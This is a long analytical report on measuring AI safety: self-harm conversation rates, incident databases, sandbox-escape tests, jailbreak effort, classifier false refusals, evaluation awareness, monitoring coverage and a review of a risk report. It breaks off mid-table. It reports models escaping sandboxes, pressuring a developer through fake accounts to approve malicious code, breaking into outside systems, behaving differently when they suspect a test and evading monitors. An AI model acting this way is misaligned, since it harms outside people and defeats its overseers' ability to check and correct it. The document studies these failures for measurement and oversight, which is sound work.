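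A harsher test changes how often the subject comes up. Many of the best-known lawsuits involve teenagers, and companion chatbots, which play a character or a friend, are popular with them. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Suppose users of ChatGPT's competitors raised suicide or self-harm four times as often as ChatGPT's users, as well as getting no better responses than in 2024:

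| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations, ChatGPT | 3 million | 8 million |
| Exposed conversations, other chatbots | 4 million | 16 million |
| Harmful conversations, all chatbots | 4.2 million | 12.3 million |
| Share going badly | 60% | 51% |

Harm per conversation still falls, but only by 15 per cent, and the number of harmful conversations nearly triples, so the result is much less reassuring than the original finding. An average across companies could also hide a chatbot that was getting worse for teenagers, so the framework suggests separate estimates for teenagers and for companion platforms.

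### How firm is "mitigating"?

The framework's result is 58.6 per cent mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating. These percentages are easy to misread as ordinary probabilities.

The calculation draws thousands of random values around each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in both years). It assumes that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. Roughly 82 per cent of draws are classified as mitigating and 14 per cent as escalating, and in the rest a trend is too flat to classify. The framework then penalises disagreement about direction by subtracting 14 from 82. It divides the resulting 68 or 69 per cent among the classified trajectories in their original proportions and labels the remainder "unclassifiable".

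The penalty is a sensible precaution, but the decimal places overstate the precision, because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. The calculation also draws harm and exposure independently, even though one was computed from the other, so if the user numbers are too high, both are too high and their ratio hardly changes. The bigger doubt is whether other companies resemble OpenAI. With the same error factors, the harsher scenario above comes out as about 78 per cent unclassifiable.

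For driverless cars, where companies must report crashes, the same method gives a result of 91 per cent mitigating. That estimate still uses stand-ins for mileage, but it is based on a direct count of crashes.

### What incident databases can add

Public databases of AI incidents are an alternative to one company's test scores, but searching them for cases involving chatbots and self-harm shows that their trends can establish little. Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers supply mainly from news stories, rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

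In the AI Incident Database, the framework's software found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described a general pattern, one of which was about OpenAI's statement on users showing signs of suicidal thoughts. In the other main database, run by the OECD, matches rose from 8 to 77. After a person removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

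The number of incidents in the databases is therefore a lower bound on the true figure, and in this case it is far too low to affect the estimate. An incident must pass six stages to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 2 per cent would enter the database. Harm from a private conversation usually goes undetected, because nobody else knows about it.

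The totals also reflect how each database works. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes adding 148 entries to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1618. A large group came from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed election deepfakes there and worked backwards through the local press. The Kosovo entries are useful because they preserve cases that international media missed, but they can't be used to tell whether Kosovo has more AI incidents than Albania.

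The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, over ten times as many. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software that assigns the label applies it broadly. Entries from that week include a warning by China's spy chief, a call by AI executives to slow development, and a study comparing language models to a "cognitive virus". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the entries come from clusters of articles in a news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, so a long court case may be counted several times.

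The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. As a rate, this has the wrong denominator, because it would fall if newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, even if no one were safer.

A tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type and severity, so it has the same gaps as those reports and isn't a third, independent count. Severity is also hard to judge. In a pilot with ten incidents, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found only "fair" agreement between two expert reviewers (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Software's severity ratings would therefore be uncertain even if they matched the experts'.

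### Correcting for delay, publicity and growth

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats incident reports the way epidemiologists treat reports of disease. It corrects the counts by estimating how many recent incidents have not yet been reported, dividing by a measure of use, and removing the effect of publicity. For deepfakes, it tracks publicity through Google searches.

Reporting delays can greatly reduce the incident count for the latest quarter. The paper examined 75 incidents with self-driving cars from 2014 to 2025 and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that average, only about 22 per cent of a quarter's incidents will be in the database when the quarter ends. Nine recorded incidents would then imply about 40 in total. Without this correction, the latest quarter will nearly always look like an improvement,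 and alerts based on the count will nearly always come late.

The corrected figures are meant for assigning each type of harm to one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. The statistics were not enough to do this alone, because more than half of the months in the self-driving data had no incidents, which gives a model little information. The paper concludes that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the models as one source of evidence. This is slower than an automatic trigger, and two panels might disagree, but it suits such sparse data.

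*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tracks incidents and usage for frontier AI as a whole, using indices that each combine several sources into one trend. To check that no single source explained why usage had grown faster than incidents, the paper recalculated the indices without one component, and then without two. This is a good test of whether one odd series drives the result, but it cannot detect a fault that all the series share.

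An insurer also needs a measure of severity, because expected losses can rise even as the incident rate falls. If incidents per use halve while the average loss per incident triples, the expected loss per use rises by 50 per cent. The same paper describes the worst AI incidents as becoming more severe, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

### How two developers can swap places

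All these estimates use whatever measure of activity was available. Even with perfect data, someone would have to choose a unit of activity, and that choice can determine which chatbot looks safer.

This example uses two hypothetical developers and one kind of incident, in which an AI system gets into an outside organisation's computers without permission. Developer A runs a popular chatbot and a small agent service that browses the web. Developer B mostly sells coding agents that work in sealed-off environments. In one month, A has 40 incidents and B has 60.

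| Denominator | A's activity | B's activity | A's rate | B's rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million | 0.4 per million | 6 per million | A |
| Conversations | 2 billion | 300 million | 0.02 per million | 0.2 per million | A |
| Tokens | 4 trillion | 12 trillion | 10 per trillion | 5 per trillion | B |
| Tasks | 50 million | 100 million | 0.8 per million | 0.6 per million | B |
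| Agent-hours | 2 million | 40 million | 20 per million | 1.5 per million | B |
| Agent-hours with access to outside systems | 2 million | 2 million | 20 per million | 30 per million | A |

Each developer could publish a truthful rate that makes it look safer than the other.

A rate per user is the easiest to understand, but it counts a person who asks for one recipe a month the same as a person who runs agents all day. A rate per conversation has a similar problem because it counts short and long conversations equally. Some of the people in the self-harm lawsuits exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and responses can get worse as a conversation grows longer.

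Tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, are easy to count because companies bill for them. But a new model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens for the same work, so its incident rate per token falls even if safety hasn't changed. Counting tasks avoids this problem but requires an agreed definition of a task, including whether fixing a typo and building a website each count as one. Agent-hours measure how long a system acts on its own, but faster hardware lets an agent do more, and perhaps cause more damage, in an hour.

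For break-ins, the last row is the best of the six because it comes closest to counting only the time in which harm could have happened. A's chatbot users who asked for recipes posed no risk of a break-in, and neither did most of B's sealed-off agents, if the seals held. For self-harm, the equivalent denominator is the number of conversations in which the user raises the subject. A shared reporting scheme should not try to use one denominator for every AI harm, because none will work for all of them.

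Even the best unit of exposure can fail when a serious incident occurs. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access when they attacked Hugging Face, so a count of hours with permitted access would have shown zero exposure for a serious incident. A developer should report break-ins from supposedly sealed environments separately, using all hours in such environments as the denominator.

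### What developers publish, and why they hold back

Besides its 0.15 per cent figure, OpenAI publishes data on how people use its chatbot. *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, age group and whether they concern work. It also ranks countries by messages per person. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, where much of the exposure to agent incidents would be.

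None of this provides a denominator. When OpenAI launched the data, its guide defined every measure as a share or a rank, calculated from a sample of 100,000 messages a month. A share alone doesn't show whether the number of messages rose or fell. If messages about relationships fell from 4 per cent of the total to 3 per cent while the total doubled, their number would rise by 50 per cent.

In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.1. The 86 per cent is not directly comparable with the 91 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, because the companies used different conversations and graders. Changing the type of test can also shift a score by more than the gap between those two results, as Opus 4.5 scored 98.6 per cent on single messages with a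 clear risk. Anthropic's results do not include how often users raise the subject, so they cannot be used to estimate the number of harmful conversations.

In its research on emotional use, Anthropic found that Claude resists the user's requests in fewer than 10 per cent of coaching or counselling conversations. This is a share of conversations, whereas OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is a share of users.

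Privacy partly explains why companies withhold usage data. OpenAI adds random noise to its published usage shares so that nobody can learn about an individual message, which is a real concern when a breakdown covers one topic in one small state. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold a national monthly total, which would reveal nothing about any individual.

Commercial and legal motives probably matter more. Detailed usage figures would help competitors estimate a company's revenue and costs. In a lawsuit over a death, a published failure rate could help show that the company knew of the danger. The first company to publish also gets most of the attention. OpenAI's disclosure became the basis for estimating harm across the industry and an entry in an incident database. Google, which had published no such figure, avoided both. As long as disclosure is voluntary, keeping quiet is safer for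 each company, which is a good argument for requiring all of them to report at the same time.

### What a shared scheme would need

A scheme for measuring self-harm conversations could start with each developer sending the same few monthly totals to a body they all trust with confidential data, such as a national statistics office or a safety regulator. That body would publish rates, or broad bands if exact figures were too sensitive. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies' models underlie more than 80 per cent of deployments, so reports from a few developers would cover most use.

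The totals would be comparable only if the scheme settled several matters in advance:

- **Definitions.** Developers need one description of an exposed conversation and one of a bad response, with worked examples. Even clinicians reviewing responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.
- **Detection.** Every company's detector should run on the same set of labelled conversations, so that the collecting body can correct for what each one misses or wrongly flags.
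- **Breakdowns.** Separate totals for teenagers, companion products and very long conversations would stop a good average from hiding a bad exception.
- **Continuity.** OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. When a company changes its detector, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a month. If the old one finds 0.15 per cent and the new one 0.10, analysts can multiply the earlier figures by two-thirds and keep the trend.
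- **Checking.** An outside auditor should be able to recount a sample, because a company can lower its rate by flagging a large number of harmless conversations as exposed.

The last risk is serious because a company can lower its reported rate by widening its definition of an exposed conversation. A company with 1,000 bad responses in 10,000 exposed conversations has a rate of 10 per cent. If it also counted any conversation that mentions sadness as exposed, it might have 1,050 bad responses in 50,000 conversations and report a rate of about 2 per cent.

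Usage is hardest to estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When someone runs one on their own computer, no one, including the developer, has a log. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a million customers of a companion app while a thousand others go unused. The GitHub stars used as a proxy for deepfake use have the same weakness.

Some of that use could still be measured. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers could report hours or tokens, and the makers of companion apps could report conversations whichever model they use. For the rest, the best option is probably a survey. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends surveys for harms too private for incident reports, and existing surveys already cover related subjects. In one from October 2025, 35 per cent of American adults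 under 50 reported using AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. A regular survey could cover which chatbot people used, whether they had discussed suicidal thoughts with it and how it responded. Some people would not answer honestly, and the most badly harmed could not answer. But the survey would not depend on any company's logs, and comparing its results with developers' totals would give a rough idea of how much use the logs miss.

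## Claude Mythos 5.2 and its safeguards: what a failure rate shows

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a figure that looks like a safety indicator. It had run the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with deliberate gaps and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another current Claude model, and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, described the change as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

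### What the 3.1 per cent counts

The failure rate is measured per test scenario. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 1,800 scenarios, so Mythos 5.2 used outside material in about 56 of them and Mythos 5 in about 700. The test deliberately left gaps in the sandbox, and most ordinary agent sessions have no such gaps, so the rate cannot be used as a failure rate per million ordinary sessions.

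Anthropic has described a second, similar test, called Siren, in more detail in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). The test gives a model a routine task and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The instructions never permit the model to leave the sandbox, though some add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

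Siren separates behaviours that a single "escape rate" would combine. The table shows its results for the newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series) alongside the figure from the other test.

| What counts as a failure | Test | Rate for the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Siren | 21–32% |
| Using material from outside | The 1,800-scenario test | 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 |
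| Using it in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed | Siren | 0.6–1.6% |

The first row matters most to an engineer securing the sandbox, because a model that explores outside it has already found the gap. The last row is closer to a judgement of the model's conduct. Mythos 5 scored 25.8 per cent there, so both tests show a large improvement.

The rate also depends on how the scenarios are worded. When Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, five of the six models reached outside less often, by 23 to 26 percentage points. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by 6 points at most. A company could therefore greatly improve its published figure by rewriting the test. Keeping the scenarios fixed prevents this and makes a comparison between two models much more reliable than either model's rate alone.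 Anthropic cautions that the results do not translate directly into risk in real use, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report on Siren.

### How much of the difference could be chance

For a rate *p* measured over *n* independent scenarios, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 1,800 scenarios, that gives:

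| Model | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.3–3.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.5–4.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 36.7–41.3% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of plus or minus about 1.15 points, so their results are no reason to call either model safer than the other. Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference that small. An alert level that tripped whenever a new model scored 0.2 points worse than the last would mostly respond to noise.

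The formula also treats every scenario as independent evidence, which is generous. Siren's 1,700 scenarios come from 26 sandboxes, about 65 each, and a model that finds the gap in one sandbox will probably find it again when only the task changes. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of scenarios in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. With *m* at 65 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 7.4, so the 1,700 scenarios count as about 230 independent ones. The interval around Mythos 5's 25.8 per cent would widen from about 24–28 per cent to 20–31 per cent. The improvement would still be clear after this correction, but small differences between models would not.

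### Whether a model tries and whether it succeeds

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, published a result that seems to point the other way. The institute had asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a program monitored their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

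Anthropic measured how often the model escapes unprompted, while AISI measured how often it succeeds when it tries. The two results are compatible because a model can become less likely to escape unprompted while becoming more capable of escaping.

AISI's denominator matters too. The 45 per cent leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part, which were 64 per cent of the total. Over all runs, the rate of undetected escape was:

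0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16 per cent

An earlier model that never refused and succeeded in 14 per cent of its attempts would have a rate of 14 per cent on either measure. Mythos 5.2 would look three times as dangerous as that model per attempt, but hardly more dangerous per run. The rate per attempt is the better guide if someone might remove the model's refusals or if refusals could fail under pressure. The rate per run describes the version that AISI tested, an early one with its safeguards switched off. AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so the 45 per cent rate applies to the weakest sandbox and should not be quoted for sandboxes in general.

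### Harmful requests that get through and harmless ones that do not

A safeguard against misuse can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. It is easy to reduce either kind of failure by allowing more of the other. For example, a filter that blocks everything lets no harmful request through, so a published failure rate on harmful requests means little without the false-refusal rate.

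Both rates describe a product and its settings more than a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone can use it. A failure rate for Mythos on a hacking request would therefore be little evidence of what a Fable user can obtain.

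Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports mixed results. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved both results, which is another reason to name the configuration along with the rate.

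Conversation length can affect failure rates more than the choice of model does. In Anthropic's self-harm tests, Claude Opus 4.5 failed about ten times as often in longer conversations as on single messages, so the single-message rate alone would greatly understate the risk in longer conversations.

Many developers add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tried 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts on a model. 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

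That price sounds tiny, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful, and these rates apply:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 956 | 44 |
| Harmless requests (extra refusals only) | 38,000 | about 9.96 million |

The classifier blocks about 40 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is probably worthwhile for preventing help with a biological weapon but would be absurd for preventing mild rudeness. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and accepts that they will block some harmless work. These classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less heavily protected model.

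### Hours of expert effort

AISI also measures a safeguard by timing how long experts take to defeat it. The experts look for a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail measure would have shown no progress. But the time its experts needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

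Effort has a practical meaning that a percentage lacks. Seven hours of skilled work will deter a casual user but not a determined group, and a developer can compare that time with how quickly its own staff would notice the attack and respond. Effort also remains a useful measure when nearly every prompt in a standard test already fails.

The measure is noisier than a 40-fold improvement suggests, because each jailbreak search yields only one measured time. Suppose each safeguard was tested with one search, and an ongoing search is equally likely to succeed in any given hour. The times for two equally strong safeguards would then differ by a factor of 39 or more in one comparison out of twenty. Real search times probably vary less, since experts build on what they learn. Even so, a regulator that sets a target in expert hours should ask for several independent teams and report the spread of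 their times.

The hours also describe only the first success. Once an attacker shares a working method, the next person can repeat it in minutes, so a developer should track how long it takes to fix a known weakness as well as how long it takes to find one.

Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. This is more reassuring the harder people looked. By the rule of three, if testers searched for 300 hours and found none, we could be 95 per cent confident that testers like these succeed less than once per 100 hours. If they searched for only three hours, we could be equally confident only that they succeed less than once per hour.

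### One success in many tries

A misuser needs a safeguard to fail only once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attempts is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 attempts, which a program can make in a few minutes.

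In practice, attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. An average failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that every request has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, or that requests on one subject in a hundred always get through and the rest never do. In the second case, someone asking about a guarded subject gains nothing by trying again, while someone asking about the unguarded one succeeds at once. The two safeguards would get the same score on average in a test that tried each subject once, but the developer of the second could fix it by guarding that one subject. Repeating each test prompt many times and publishing how the failures cluster would show the difference.

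Attackers also learn, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. If it starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent if it stays at 1 per cent. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in an AISI study of one monitoring program, the share of harmful actions it missed rose from at most 0.5 per cent to 23 per cent once the attacks were better prepared.

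If the developer suspends an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with one account and a 1 per cent chance per attempt has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding overall. With twenty accounts, the attacker gets a hundred attempts and about a 63 per cent chance. An estimate of risk therefore needs to include the success rate per attempt, how many attempts the system allows, how fast attackers improve and how soon someone notices. A developer could reflect these conditions better by reporting success within a fixed budget, such as 100 attempts or ten expert hours, instead of success per attempt.

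### When the model suspects a test

A frontier model can often distinguish a test from real use, so its test results may be a less reliable guide to its later behaviour than a braking test is for a car. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider decline in people's ability to oversee these systems.

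Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. A cautious model might note that a request looks artificial and then behave exactly as it would have anyway. If it behaves differently, though, the test result can be badly wrong about deployment. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it does not:

rate in the test = 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 2.7%

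rate in use, if it suspects a test 10 per cent of the time = 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%

A larger sample would not help, because ten thousand scenarios of the same kind would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Looking only at cases where the model wrote nothing about suspecting a test is also weak. Only 40 of 1,000 cases would qualify, and by the rule of three, finding no failures in those 40 would rule out only failure rates above about 7.5 per cent. Those 40 might also be unusual, for instance shorter or less tempting, and a model may detect that it is in a test without writing it down.

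Anthropic has looked for such hidden awareness by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one automated audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's figures come from different cases and a different method than AISI's 96 per cent, so they do not correct it. They are arguably more worrying, since they concern the model's choices. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because nobody can adjust the failure rate without knowing the size of the effect. An experiment could estimate it by running the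 same scenario with and without signs of a test.

The same uncertainty applies to the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI differ on whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. Anthropic has said that it has not fully established the cause, although it thinks training on respecting boundaries probably contributed. Both explanations could be partly true. Training models to pass tests would be a further problem, but a model can behave better when it thinks it is being watched even without such training.

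When a model may suspect that it is being tested, a bad result is more reliable evidence than a good one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test in which it had internet access. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. In one run the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

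They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An indicator would then count such failures in its numerator. A developer that excluded every run in which the model's reasoning showed doubt about the scenario would have removed the AISI incident, which caused real harm, from its statistics.

### Monitoring coverage as a leading indicator

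If tests before release cannot show how a model will behave, the developer has to monitor it afterwards. Monitoring coverage, the share of agent activity that a monitor checks, is a natural leading indicator.

Coverage has to be measured against everything that could go wrong, and it is easy to leave some of it out. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth case. The company noticed them only in August, while it was gathering material for METR. A July report of 100 per cent coverage would have counted only the 141,000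 transcripts, so it would have been wrong about the tests as a whole.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is good evidence that there was no large hidden group of similar cases. It is weaker evidence of how well the search detects such incidents, because finding all four known incidents is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47 per cent, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like.

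The wider search also shows how a large denominator can make a failure rate look low. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely. The three incidents in the original 141,000 transcripts give a rate of one in 47,000.

Coverage does not measure how much the monitor detects. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that monitorability is falling, in some respects faster than they had expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Without any written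 working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best.

A developer's coverage can therefore rise while its protection falls:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent activity monitored | 60% | 95% |
| Harmful actions the monitor catches, where it is running | 90% | 55% |
| Harmful actions caught overall | 54% | 52% |

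The figures are hypothetical, but the product in the last row is the quantity to track. The developer should also separate monitoring that blocks an action before it runs from monitoring that reviews it afterwards, because a later review can help explain a break-in but cannot stop it.

Counts from a monitor need the same care. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses from the model). At 100 million monitored completions a month, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 10,000 events, plus any that the monitor missed or that happened in unmonitored work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own counts of cheating by models as lower-bound estimates because its detection method can miss cases, even though the method was tested against examples that people had identified by hand.

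### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The hardest use of these measures is to support a claim that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes that claim about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It argues that Claude models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The company rates its protections as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. It also lists limits to its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

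Anthropic has raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, a change the September system card attributes to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames those incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

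METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

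A simple product shows why the reason for agreeing matters:

chance of catastrophe = chance of severe misalignment × chance the model is able to cause a catastrophe × chance that nothing stops it

Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the first factor, the chance of severe misalignment, and partly on the third, the chance of failing to stop it. METR's agreement relies mostly on the second, ability. If misalignment had a 5 per cent chance, ability 2 per cent and failure to stop it 40 per cent, the product would be 0.04 per cent. If ability rose to 50 per cent and the other two factors stayed the same, the product would be 1 per cent. Developers are working hardest to increase ability, so an assessment that depends on it can go out of date with the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remained low for Mythos 5.2, but criticises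 some of Anthropic's other risk decisions.

The review's most direct finding on monitoring came from examples in the internal risk report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did disclose one gap in coverage. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, lists among its topics an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

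METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal report, so METR did not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

METR (2026) had earlier reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the danger of AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought that the report's evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

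Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold individual examples, since a description of how an agent evaded a monitor could help someone repeat it. Those reasons hardly apply to totals. The company could publish the share of internal agent activity that it monitors, the share that a monitor can block in time, the catch rate on staged incidents, and the number of real incidents first found by other means. An outside reviewer could check the totals against the withheld cases, and readers would know roughly how much the public version left out.

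## From discovery to fix: time to remediation in the 2026 agent breaches

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI opened a security incident over an internal software service that its test agents had taken over. Engineers had a rebuilt version running five and a half hours later, a short time to remediation if the rebuild counts as the fix. Within two days, however, agents had used the rebuilt service to reach the internet, and from there they broke into Hugging Face.

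### Eight dates for one problem

A duration needs a start and an end, and a safety problem has at least eight dates that could serve as one or the other:

1. Start: the first unauthorised act.
2. Detection: a person or a monitor first notices something wrong.
3. Containment: the harm stops, although its cause may remain.
4. Notice: the responsible company tells those affected.
5. Public disclosure: anyone tells the public.
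6. Fix: the cause is gone.
7. Verified fix: a test confirms that the fix works.
8. Recurrence: the problem comes back.

The repair in early July took between five hours and three weeks, depending on which start and end points are used. The times below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time to remediation |
|---|---|---|
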